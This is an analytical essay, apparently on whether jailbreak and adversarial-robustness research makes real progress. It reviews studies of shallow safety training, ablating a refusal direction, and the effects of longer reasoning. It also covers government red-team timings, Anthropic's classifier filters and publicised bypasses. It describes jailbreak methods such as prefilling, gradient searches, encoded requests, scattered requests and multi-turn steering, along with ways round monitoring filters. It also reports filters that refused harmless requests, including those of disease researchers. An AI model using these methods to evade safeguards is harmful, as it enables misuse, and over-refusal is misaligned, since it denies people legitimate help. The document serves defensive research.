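One might also expect a network that stops using useful patterns to become less accurate. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and only two of the robust models were more accurate, each by about 0.4 points. This is weaker support, because researchers had already noticed such a loss of accuracy and Ilyas and colleagues describe cases in which it needn't occur.

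Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features in three kinds of learning that do not use labels. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features kept as little as 31% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, while robust features kept 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

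Crawford and colleagues found that some adversarial examples don't use such features and instead exploit a flaw in one particular trained network. They tested this by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples still got the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time. Examples built not to fool other copies of the network got that label only 4% of the time and went back to the original label 86% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial examples might have other causes.

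Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They suspect that networks represent more features in their activations than they can keep separate, so a small change to one feature disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the overlap. They also write that researchers have reached no consensus on the basic cause, which is fair, since several explanations are partly confirmed.

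### Two reasons why safety training fails

Researchers have had less time to explain jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can write a request so that refusing would mean breaking a harmless instruction or writing something improbable. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general skills from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it can understand some requests, such as those in an unusual encoding, that its safety training didn't prepare it for.

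Both ideas are so broad that almost any jailbreak can be explained by one of them after the fact, so it matters more how they do in tests. Wei and colleagues used the ideas to design new attacks and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests. They then tried the best attacks on another 317 requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the results. Both models refused all 317 when no attack was used. The best attack on each model combined both ideas and succeeded on 93% of these requests for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude. For 96% of the requests to GPT-4 and 99% of those to Claude, at least one of the three attacks tried at this stage succeeded.

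They also changed the part of an attack meant to make it work. One attack gave GPT-4 rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and it succeeded on 25% of the 32 requests. When they reversed the rules, it never succeeded. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Yet at least one other attack worked on Claude for each of the 32 requests, as we would expect if safety training covers only a narrow range of inputs.

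Mismatched generalization also implies that a more capable model can be easier to attack. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 but 3% of the time against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually could not understand them. Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data alone would not solve either problem.

That prediction is hard to test because developers change their safety training with each new model. Xu and colleagues found lower attack success on some newer models, but this doesn't isolate the effect of scale. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization more directly, and reports that attack techniques a model resists one at a time can still succeed when combined. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines both ideas by looking at which kinds of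 language each stage of training covers, but describes the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood.

### Safety in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made the narrower and more easily tested claim that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. When they compared models with and without safety training on the same harmful answers, the predicted probabilities differed most at the beginning and much less later. They then took two models without safety training and made their answers begin with a standard refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for one model and from 85% to 1% for the other, so a model can look safe even if it has learned little more than how to begin its answers.

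A hypothetical example shows why this is fragile. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of beginning a harmful answer, and a 90% chance of completing one it has begun. The chance of a complete harmful answer is then 0.09%, but it rises to 90% if an attacker can get the model past the opening.

This flaw would explain several attacks that had seemed unrelated. Prefilling attacks supply the start of the model's answer. Gradient attacks such as GCG usually search for text that makes an agreeable opening likely, and other attacks vary the sampling settings until the model begins differently. If these attacks share a cause, training the model to refuse later in its answer should weaken all of them. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and on ordinary requests so that it stayed useful. The table shows attack success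 rates before and after this training. Two of the attacks have results for two sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

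The prefilling attacks closely resemble the new training examples, so the large drop in their success rate is unsurprising. The results for GCG and varied sampling are better evidence, because the training did not include those attacks. But GCG still succeeded almost one time in five, and an attacker who knew about the deeper training would probably aim beyond the opening of the response.

The explanation also led to a prediction about fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further on their own examples. Six training steps on harmful examples had raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. Limiting changes to those tokens should therefore preserve the model's safety. A new training rule that did this reduced harmful answers after a full fine-tuning attack from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama 2, and from 81.6% to 1.9%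 on Gemma. Both models still learned ordinary tasks about as well as before, except that Llama 2 scored about four points lower on school mathematics. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could enforce this rule, but someone with their own copy of the model can ignore it.

The idea persists in more recent work. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as still shallow, and proposes making the model assess a request and reach an explicit decision before it answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies the idea by showing that a model can recognise harm partway through a harmful answer. If researchers insert at that point the marker that normally opens the model's turn, they can read this recognition from the activations there, and the signal becomes clearer as the answer goes on. Safety training may therefore be shallow only in its effect on what the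 model writes, not on what it represents.

### A direction for refusal

Researchers can treat a model's activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, subtracts the average point for harmless requests from the average point for harmful ones to get a direction, r. If refusal depends on r, removing r should stop the model from refusing, and adding r should make it refuse harmless requests.

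Removing a direction is simple arithmetic. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activations are

a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂

In two dimensions, with a = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4), so the component along r disappears and the rest stays the same. Arditi and colleagues removed r at every layer and for every token, then tested the models on 100 harmful instructions. The models had originally refused nearly all of these, but without r they refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. Both halves of the prediction came true, although the prediction and the tests appeared in the same paper.

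The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Each kind has its own direction, and similar kinds have similar directions. But pushing a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones.

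Refusal is therefore more complicated than Arditi and colleagues' title implies, but researchers can still control it through a few directions in the activations. Much as in Lakatos's account of Prout, later researchers corrected the theory by following up its predictions, and they learned more about refusal than they would have by only collecting successful jailbreaks.

### Longer reasoning

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can allow them more or less of it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini increasing amounts of computation for reasoning, without training them against the attacks being tested. More reasoning made the models more robust across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate approached zero.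 In some important cases, however, extra reasoning did not reliably help. Wei and colleagues' warning was about larger models and more training data, so these results don't contradict it.

Zaremba and colleagues present this as an experimental result rather than a prediction they made beforehand, so later tests are more informative. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They also noticed that earlier work had assumed attackers cannot see the reasoning, and the benefit turned out to depend on this hidden lemma. When attackers could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust, which matters a great deal to anyone who runs an open model or shows its reasoning to users. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough either, since attackers can sometimes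 extract it or affect it through the tools a model uses.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness the closer the parts of an attacked input are to what the model saw in training. Two predictions follow from this hypothesis that don't follow from a general belief that reasoning helps. Models that are already robust should gain more than vulnerable ones, and vulnerable models should start to gain if the attacker has to make smaller changes. Tests supported both predictions, and extra reasoning also helped against white-box attacks on images.

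Of the language-model explanations, this hypothesis comes closest to the kind of theory Lakatos wanted. It explains an earlier success, predicts when that success should not occur, and connects it with adversarial training, which brings attacked inputs closer to the training data. It also gives defenders a reason to use both methods together.

### Predicting failure and providing protection

A sceptic can accept all of this and still call defense research degenerating, because many of the confirmed predictions are about how models fail. Wei and colleagues' best-supported prediction was that their attacks would work. Arditi and colleagues found a way to turn off refusal. The researchers who correctly predicted that defenses that hide gradients would fail were also working on attacks.

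Correctly predicting a failure counts on Lakatos's test, but only in favour of the programme whose assumptions the prediction supports. An accurate prediction that safety training will miss encoded requests does not support the hard core of robust training. It fits better with system design, where researchers expect some attacks on the model to succeed.

Researchers have also predicted some protections correctly. Adversarially trained models resisted attacks that the designers of the training hadn't used, deeper refusals weakened attacks that weren't in the training examples, and fine-tuning did less damage when it left the first tokens unchanged. Derya and Sunar used work on refusal to predict correctly that their detector, RTV, would be hard to evade.

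But researchers have been worse at predicting what will protect a model than at predicting failures. The hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues, for example, explained models' weakness to attack much better than it helped remove it. They filtered the non-robust features out of CIFAR-10, expecting an ordinary network trained on the filtered images to be robust, and reported good robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the network kept 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Some non-robust features had remained in the filtered images. Li and colleagues had also found little robustness under AutoAttack.

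The successful protections also haven't been tested equally hard. Outsiders have been trying to break adversarial training since 2017, while Qi and colleagues tested deeper refusals themselves, using existing kinds of attack. Circuit Breakers also looked strong until an adaptive attack succeeded every time. So although the prediction about deeper refusals was confirmed, they aren't yet an established defense.

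### How much a certificate covers

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem, since no attacker can break a correct proof, but its guarantees cover only very small changes. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels, each with three colour values. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over all these values, moves each by only about 0.4 of a step on the 255-step scale. On RobustBench, an attacker can move every value by 4 steps, a change of length 6.1. Cohen and colleagues report results for changes up to length 3, where the classifier is provably right on only 12% of the pictures.

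Jailbreaks are even harder to certify against, because they have no agreed ε and even the later smoothing methods need a defined region to certify. By the standard Lakatos applied to Carnap, certification has made real progress on the image problem but much less on the changes attackers make in practice.

Cohen and colleagues stated the limit in the theorem itself, rather than shrinking their claim later to escape an attack, and proved that it was the best possible with the information they used. Certifying larger changes is also not always an improvement. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, about a tenth of the images that AutoAttack had changed by up to 8/255 no longer looked like their original class. A certificate that covered every change up to that size would guarantee the original label for those images too, even though people would say the label was wrong.

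## The case for progress: deployed safeguards that cost more to break

A chatbot's safeguards have improved if getting past them takes more time, skill or money than it used to, even if attackers always succeed in the end. Manufacturers rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. The best evidence for this kind of progress in chatbots comes from people who attack deployed systems with all their safeguards running.

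### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its early attacks needed little effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in 2024 tests, basic jailbreaks drew harmful answers from all four models in 90% to 100% of cases when testers repeated each attack five times.

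AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports a universal jailbreak for every system the institute has tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. But AISI's expert attackers took ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, from another released six months later.

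That ratio partly reflects the difference between reusing an attack and inventing one. The attack that broke the first model was already public, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding it. For the second model, the attackers had to develop a new one. AISI names neither model, and the comparison rests on one attack against each. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the result as an improvement "between model generations", but two models aren't enough to establish that.

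The time needed to break a model also depends heavily on which model and which requests AISI tests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (its team of attackers), calls hours a "pretty rough metric". According to Davies, the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold gap. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours, a 10-fold gap. Some of the 40-fold rise could therefore reflect whose models AISI compared, rather than when they came out. But Davies's team had also been getting better at attacks, so with its old methods, it might have needed even longer for the second model.

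AISI attributes the gains mainly to the effort and money that developers put into safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public contest, models' scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. AISI has seen much less progress on models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any filters.

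AISI's publication list included no second Trends Report as of late October 2026, but some newer results are available. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April AISI's attackers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that it took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

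Six hours is no improvement on seven, but the earlier test covered biology and this one covered hacking. If hacking was among the categories that used to take ten minutes, developers had extended strong protection to a new area. If attacks had become more efficient in the meantime, the safeguards may have improved despite the shorter time. The published figures are not enough to check either possibility. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, which also leaves a gap in the independent record.

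### Constitutional Classifiers

AISI credits part of the improvement to extra monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are filters, so they belong to the programme that did badly in the tests of Nasr and colleagues. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, whose "constitution" lists in plain language what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

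A language model writes example requests and answers for each category. Anthropic then translates and paraphrases the examples, disguises them with known kinds of jailbreak, and trains two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's prompt. The other rereads the model's answer after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold. When a new danger appears, developers can edit the list of categories, generate new examples and retrain.

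Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success exploited a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the text.

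The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more lenient version and tested it with automated attacks, including kinds they hadn't used in training. It refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not on this version with the tolerable refusal rate.

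In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a demonstration with eight levels. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that after five days, four participants had passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This would count as a refutation by the standard used for most academic defenses, but if defenses are rated like safes, by how long they resist attack, this one's rating is about five days against a crowd.

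### The second version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) starts from two kinds of attack that had beaten the first version. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, so the input filter missed it. Others made the model answer in disguised language, which seemed harmless when the output filter checked it without the question. The first version had relied on a hidden lemma, that harm would be visible in either the prompt or the answer when read alone.

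Someone who uses these attacks may get a much less capable assistant. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, where guessing scores 25%. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, it scored 49% and 32%. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage.

Their fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. They expected it to recognise scattered requests once the model began to reassemble them, and to make it harder for disguised answers to get through. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters. To save money, they put a cheap filter in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. Many false alarms from the cheap filter are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

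In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe. Like JBShield, it reads the activations that the model has already computed:

probe score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations for the current token at every layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Some harmful conversations begin harmlessly, so labeling the whole conversation "harmful" would train an ordinary probe to flag the opening too. They therefore give most weight to the tokens with the highest probe scores. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

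The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested with human attackers. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got the system to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Computing use is shown relative to the older design, which is set at 100.

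| System | Attack attempts | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers found one high-risk attack per 53,000 attempts on the older design and one per 198,000 on the final one, but these rates rest on few successes. If the older design and the exchange classifier were equally strong, luck alone would produce a gap at least as favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 successes in 993,000 attempts, and luck alone would produce a gap that large between them and the older design less than one time in twenty. Even this overstates the evidence,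 because the calculation treats every attempt as independent when many came from the same people, and because the questions and prizes changed between tests.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Cunningham and colleagues report that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that answered all eight questions. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the only high-risk attack would meet that definition because it answered at least six. The 2025 test had also required every answer, so they didn't change the requirement after seeing the results. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

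The newer systems compare less favorably with the older design on the time taken to find an attack than on the number of attempts. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only attack that did this against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before they added the new ideas. The saving in computing is much clearer, because the final system uses less than a twenty-fifth as much as the older design and appears to be at least as hard to break.

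### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 applies the two-stage design to hacking: a probe screens all traffic, and a separate classifier helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. Blocked requests usually go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

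Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though not to be perfectly robust. Testers can check this forecast. The table shows what the main outside testers had achieved by the release.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours | Single answers about finding and exploiting software flaws |
| AISI | About two more days | Several steps of some attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
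| Public bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two successes, each on one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No successes |

Whether the forecast held depends on what counts as a break. People got single answers past the classifiers within hours, but nobody had found a technique that unlocked most hacking tasks. AISI warned against using the times it reported to compare Fable 5 with other models, because its team had to adapt its methods to long tasks on a tight schedule. Several of the other testers attacked Opus 4.8, which had nearly identical safeguards, instead of Fable 5. Bounty participants also couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker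 might do.

Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5. Andre Hall of the security company 0DIN reports a similar drop in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026). Of a fixed collection of jailbreaks, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. However, this is a static evaluation by a vendor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, well beyond hacking and biology. Four families of automated attack failed most of the time against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but enough succeeded that the study describes the remaining weakness as larger than overall averages suggest.

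Claims to have broken Fable 5 appeared within days. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. In its view, Pliny had talked the model out of refusing but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers. The model's refusals and the classifiers are distinct safeguards, but the assessment of the answers is Anthropic's own.

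A bypass found by researchers at Amazon had a bigger effect. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic agrees in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass worked but disputes its importance. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It adds that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. CNAS, writing before the model returned, considered the severity of the bypass unresolved.

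No one disputes that outsiders got past the filters for some tasks, or that Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak by June 30. In September, Anthropic used a different standard for the next version, Fable 5.1, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on a draft scale that Anthropic published after the Amazon episode. The score depends on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique unlocks, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it, so a fairly broad jailbreak could still fall below critical.

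Some of this robustness made the model less useful to ordinary users, because Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. At launch, asking "What is protein?" switched a user to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Early data reported by SecurityWeek suggest that at least 95% of sessions never switched, so up to 5% may have. That upper limit is far higher than the 0.05% of requests that the January system refused, although sessions and requests aren't directly comparable.

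### Cisco's five-turn attacks

In July 2026, Cisco researchers reported that they could get information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation by gradually steering around the models' restrictions. Attack success rates reached 88%, and no model was fully resistant (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

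Cisco's 88% and AISI's seven hours measure different things. AISI timed the search for one technique that works across many requests and gives answers nearly as good as an unprotected model's. Cisco's rate is the share of attempts that produced information about biological weapons, which could mean anything from textbook background to practical help. The results would conflict only if Cisco's answers were as detailed as AISI's. At an 88% success rate, a user would rarely need a second attempt, so whatever Cisco obtained took little effort to get.

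Constantin reports that Claude had also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The same company's safeguards could therefore be too loose in one test and too strict for people with an obvious reason to ask. Making safeguards harder to break means less if they also block legitimate users, who, unlike attackers, don't want to get around them.

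### What a 40-fold rise buys

If an expert in jailbreaks charges $200 an hour, AISI's times of about 10 minutes for the first model and 7 hours for the second mean that breaking them costs about $33 and $1,400, respectively.

A curious user with two free hours can break the first model, particularly since the attack is already online, but will probably give up on the second. AISI's seven-hour figure is for an expert, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. Across thousands of such users, the added effort could prevent most casual misuse.

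For a group with $100,000 to spend, the cost of a jailbreak rises from 0.03% of the budget to 1.4%. A jailbreak would have to take 500 hours, about 70 times as long as the second model's, to use up the whole budget. The group can also reuse a universal jailbreak. If it works for 1,000 requests before the developer notices, each request costs $1.40. If somebody publishes it, everyone else again needs only a few minutes' work until the developer blocks it.

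Expert hours can also be a poor measure when attackers automate the search. A program may need many more attempts than a person but little human time, so attackers are limited instead by computing costs and the risk that the developer notices and closes the account. CNAS thinks AISI's automated technique began a period of easier attacks. But Trajectory Labs tried that technique against Fable 5's safeguards for about five days and found no universal jailbreak.

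AISI accepts that other developers will eventually build equally capable models more cheaply, some with weak safeguards or none. It argues that strong protection on today's leading models can still delay dangerous uses and give governments and others time to prepare. Even a temporary delay is valuable for that purpose, but its value depends on what people do with the time.

### Does a costlier attack mean better understanding?

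Making an attack take more time or effort doesn't by itself show that defenders have learned anything. Suppose a publisher's chatbot must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel, but a reader can extract the name with 42 questions in ten minutes. If the publisher limits everyone to one question every ten minutes, the same attack takes about seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The publisher has still learned nothing about why the filter fails.

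Developers can make attacks harder in similar ways by adding filters, closing accounts or refusing more requests. AISI's finding that robustness follows investment fits this explanation, but it would also fit if developers spent the money on learning how attacks work. Companies keep many details of deployed safeguards secret, so outsiders often can't tell which happened.

One way to tell the two apart is to measure how much computation and how many wrong refusals a defense adds. If developers only pile up filters, both should rise along with robustness. In Cunningham and colleagues' work, computation fell by more than 95% and refusals did not rise. This suggests that developers have learned more about where to find signs of harm, especially in activations the model had already computed. However, some of the saving came from newer models and ordinary engineering. Updating the main classifier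 alone cut its computation to a third.

They also explain why the probe and the classifier work well together. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks. Luo and Han's stacked filters, by contrast, seemed to miss many of the same ones. The finding gives designers a reason to pair filters that read different things, and it yields the prediction that adding another filter of the same kind will help less. However, the comparison used only static attacks.

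The exchange classifier meets the checklist for repairs fairly well. Its designers identified the assumption behind earlier failures and predicted that reading both halves of a conversation would help. New attackers then found fewer high-risk attacks per attempt, although the evidence is thin. The main results also combine all kinds of attack, so they don't show whether the improvement came from the two kinds the designers had in mind. The design later transferred from weapons questions to hacking, where Anthropic's automated attacker completed far fewer tasks than before, which there would have been little reason to expect from a fix that merely blocked the old attacks.

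Anthropic's response to the Amazon report looks more like an ad hoc repair. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine programming. It announced no prediction about other techniques. Anthropic also said that the behaviour Amazon unlocked lay within the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution. This partly narrows the original claim, since Anthropic had written in its launch document that the blocks were meant to cover activities with both offensive and defensive uses. The company did give a reason independent of the attack's success, which was that weaker models could do the same work.

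Fable 5's biology filters could provide a cleaner test. At launch they blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model as a result. If attackers need as many hours to break the new filter as the old one, Anthropic has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, but if they need far fewer, much of the original protection came from refusing to discuss biology. The announcement reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no figure for the effort needed to get past it.

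## The case that Lakatos's test does not fit security research

Anthropic's repair after the Amazon bypass looks ad hoc by Lakatos's standard, but few people would advise a company to leave a known vulnerability open until it had a general theory of vulnerabilities. The problem may be the test, which Lakatos developed mainly from the history of physics and astronomy. Researchers in those fields want explanations, and nothing they study tries to outwit them.

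Allan points out that Lakatos never explained why modern physics should be the model of rational inquiry rather than, for example, theology. Allan answers that physicists' theories led to striking predictions and working technology, which would be an incredible coincidence if their methods were irrational. A similar argument for applying the test to defenses would have to show that defenses that pass it protect people for longer than those that fail. Adversarial training passed and has lasted since 2017, while SABRE's ad hoc repairs failed one after another, but two cases are too few to show that this holds in general.

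### Is security research a science?

Security researchers disagree about what would make their field scientific. Van Oorschot's talk *Science of Security* (2018) traces a movement to make it more so. The US National Security Agency began sponsoring work on the science of security in 2008. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported on it in 2010, and the US National Academy of Sciences published a research agenda in 2017. Also in 2017, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed the movement's work alongside the philosophy of science in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. They found that most people want security research to be more scientific, but that there is little clarity about what this means and no consensus on what a science of security would look like. Van Oorschot writes in *Science, Security and Academic Literature* (2017)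 that their paper sparked a debate of its own.

If nobody agrees that the field is a science, a test for scientific progress may seem out of place. Most people who build defenses want to protect something, and a defense can do that even if its designers learn nothing from building it. The translated phrase list in the detective-novel example taught its designers nothing, yet it stopped nearly all the Portuguese attempts. A research program can therefore be degenerating and still produce useful defenses.

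But people buy protection against future attacks. Anyone who sells a filter claims that it will stop attacks nobody has tried yet, and testers can check that claim. If the designers can't say which new attacks the filter will stop, customers don't know what they have bought. A novel prediction is therefore as useful to someone who wants protection as to someone who wants an explanation. Lakatos also applied the charge of degeneration outside empirical science, to Carnap's logic.

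Lakatos's test doesn't apply to every repair. An engineer who blocks one reported attack, and claims only to have blocked it, is doing maintenance. The engineer has claimed nothing about unseen attacks, so it would be unreasonable to fault the repair for predicting nothing. The test applies once somebody presents the repair as a defense against a whole class of attacks, as academic papers on defenses usually do.

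### Opponents who adapt

Attackers read papers about defenses and change their methods in response, whereas planets' orbits don't depend on what astronomers publish. A prediction about a defense might therefore be true when its designers publish it and false a month later.

For many predictions, the objection that attackers adapt confuses the attacker with the system under study. As long as nobody changes the model or its filter, the system responds to a given input in the same way, apart from randomness in how the model picks its words. A jailbreak that someone discovers in June would have worked on the same system in March. Attackers who adapt try new inputs, but they don't change how the system responds to them. A claim that no attacker with a certain kind of access can succeed covers every input such an attacker could choose, so it also covers attackers who adapt.

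Other predictions, such as how many customers will lose data next year or how long the next break will take, do depend on what attackers decide to do, and they can go out of date as attackers gain skill. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with bacteria, which evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they can still explain how a drug kills bacteria and predict that heavy use will spread resistance. Security researchers can likewise make and test predictions, though a confirmed one may not hold for as long when attackers adapt.

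### Attackers need only one success

A defender and an attacker make claims of different logical forms:

Defender: for every allowed input, the system's response is acceptable.
Attacker: there is an allowed input for which the response is unacceptable.

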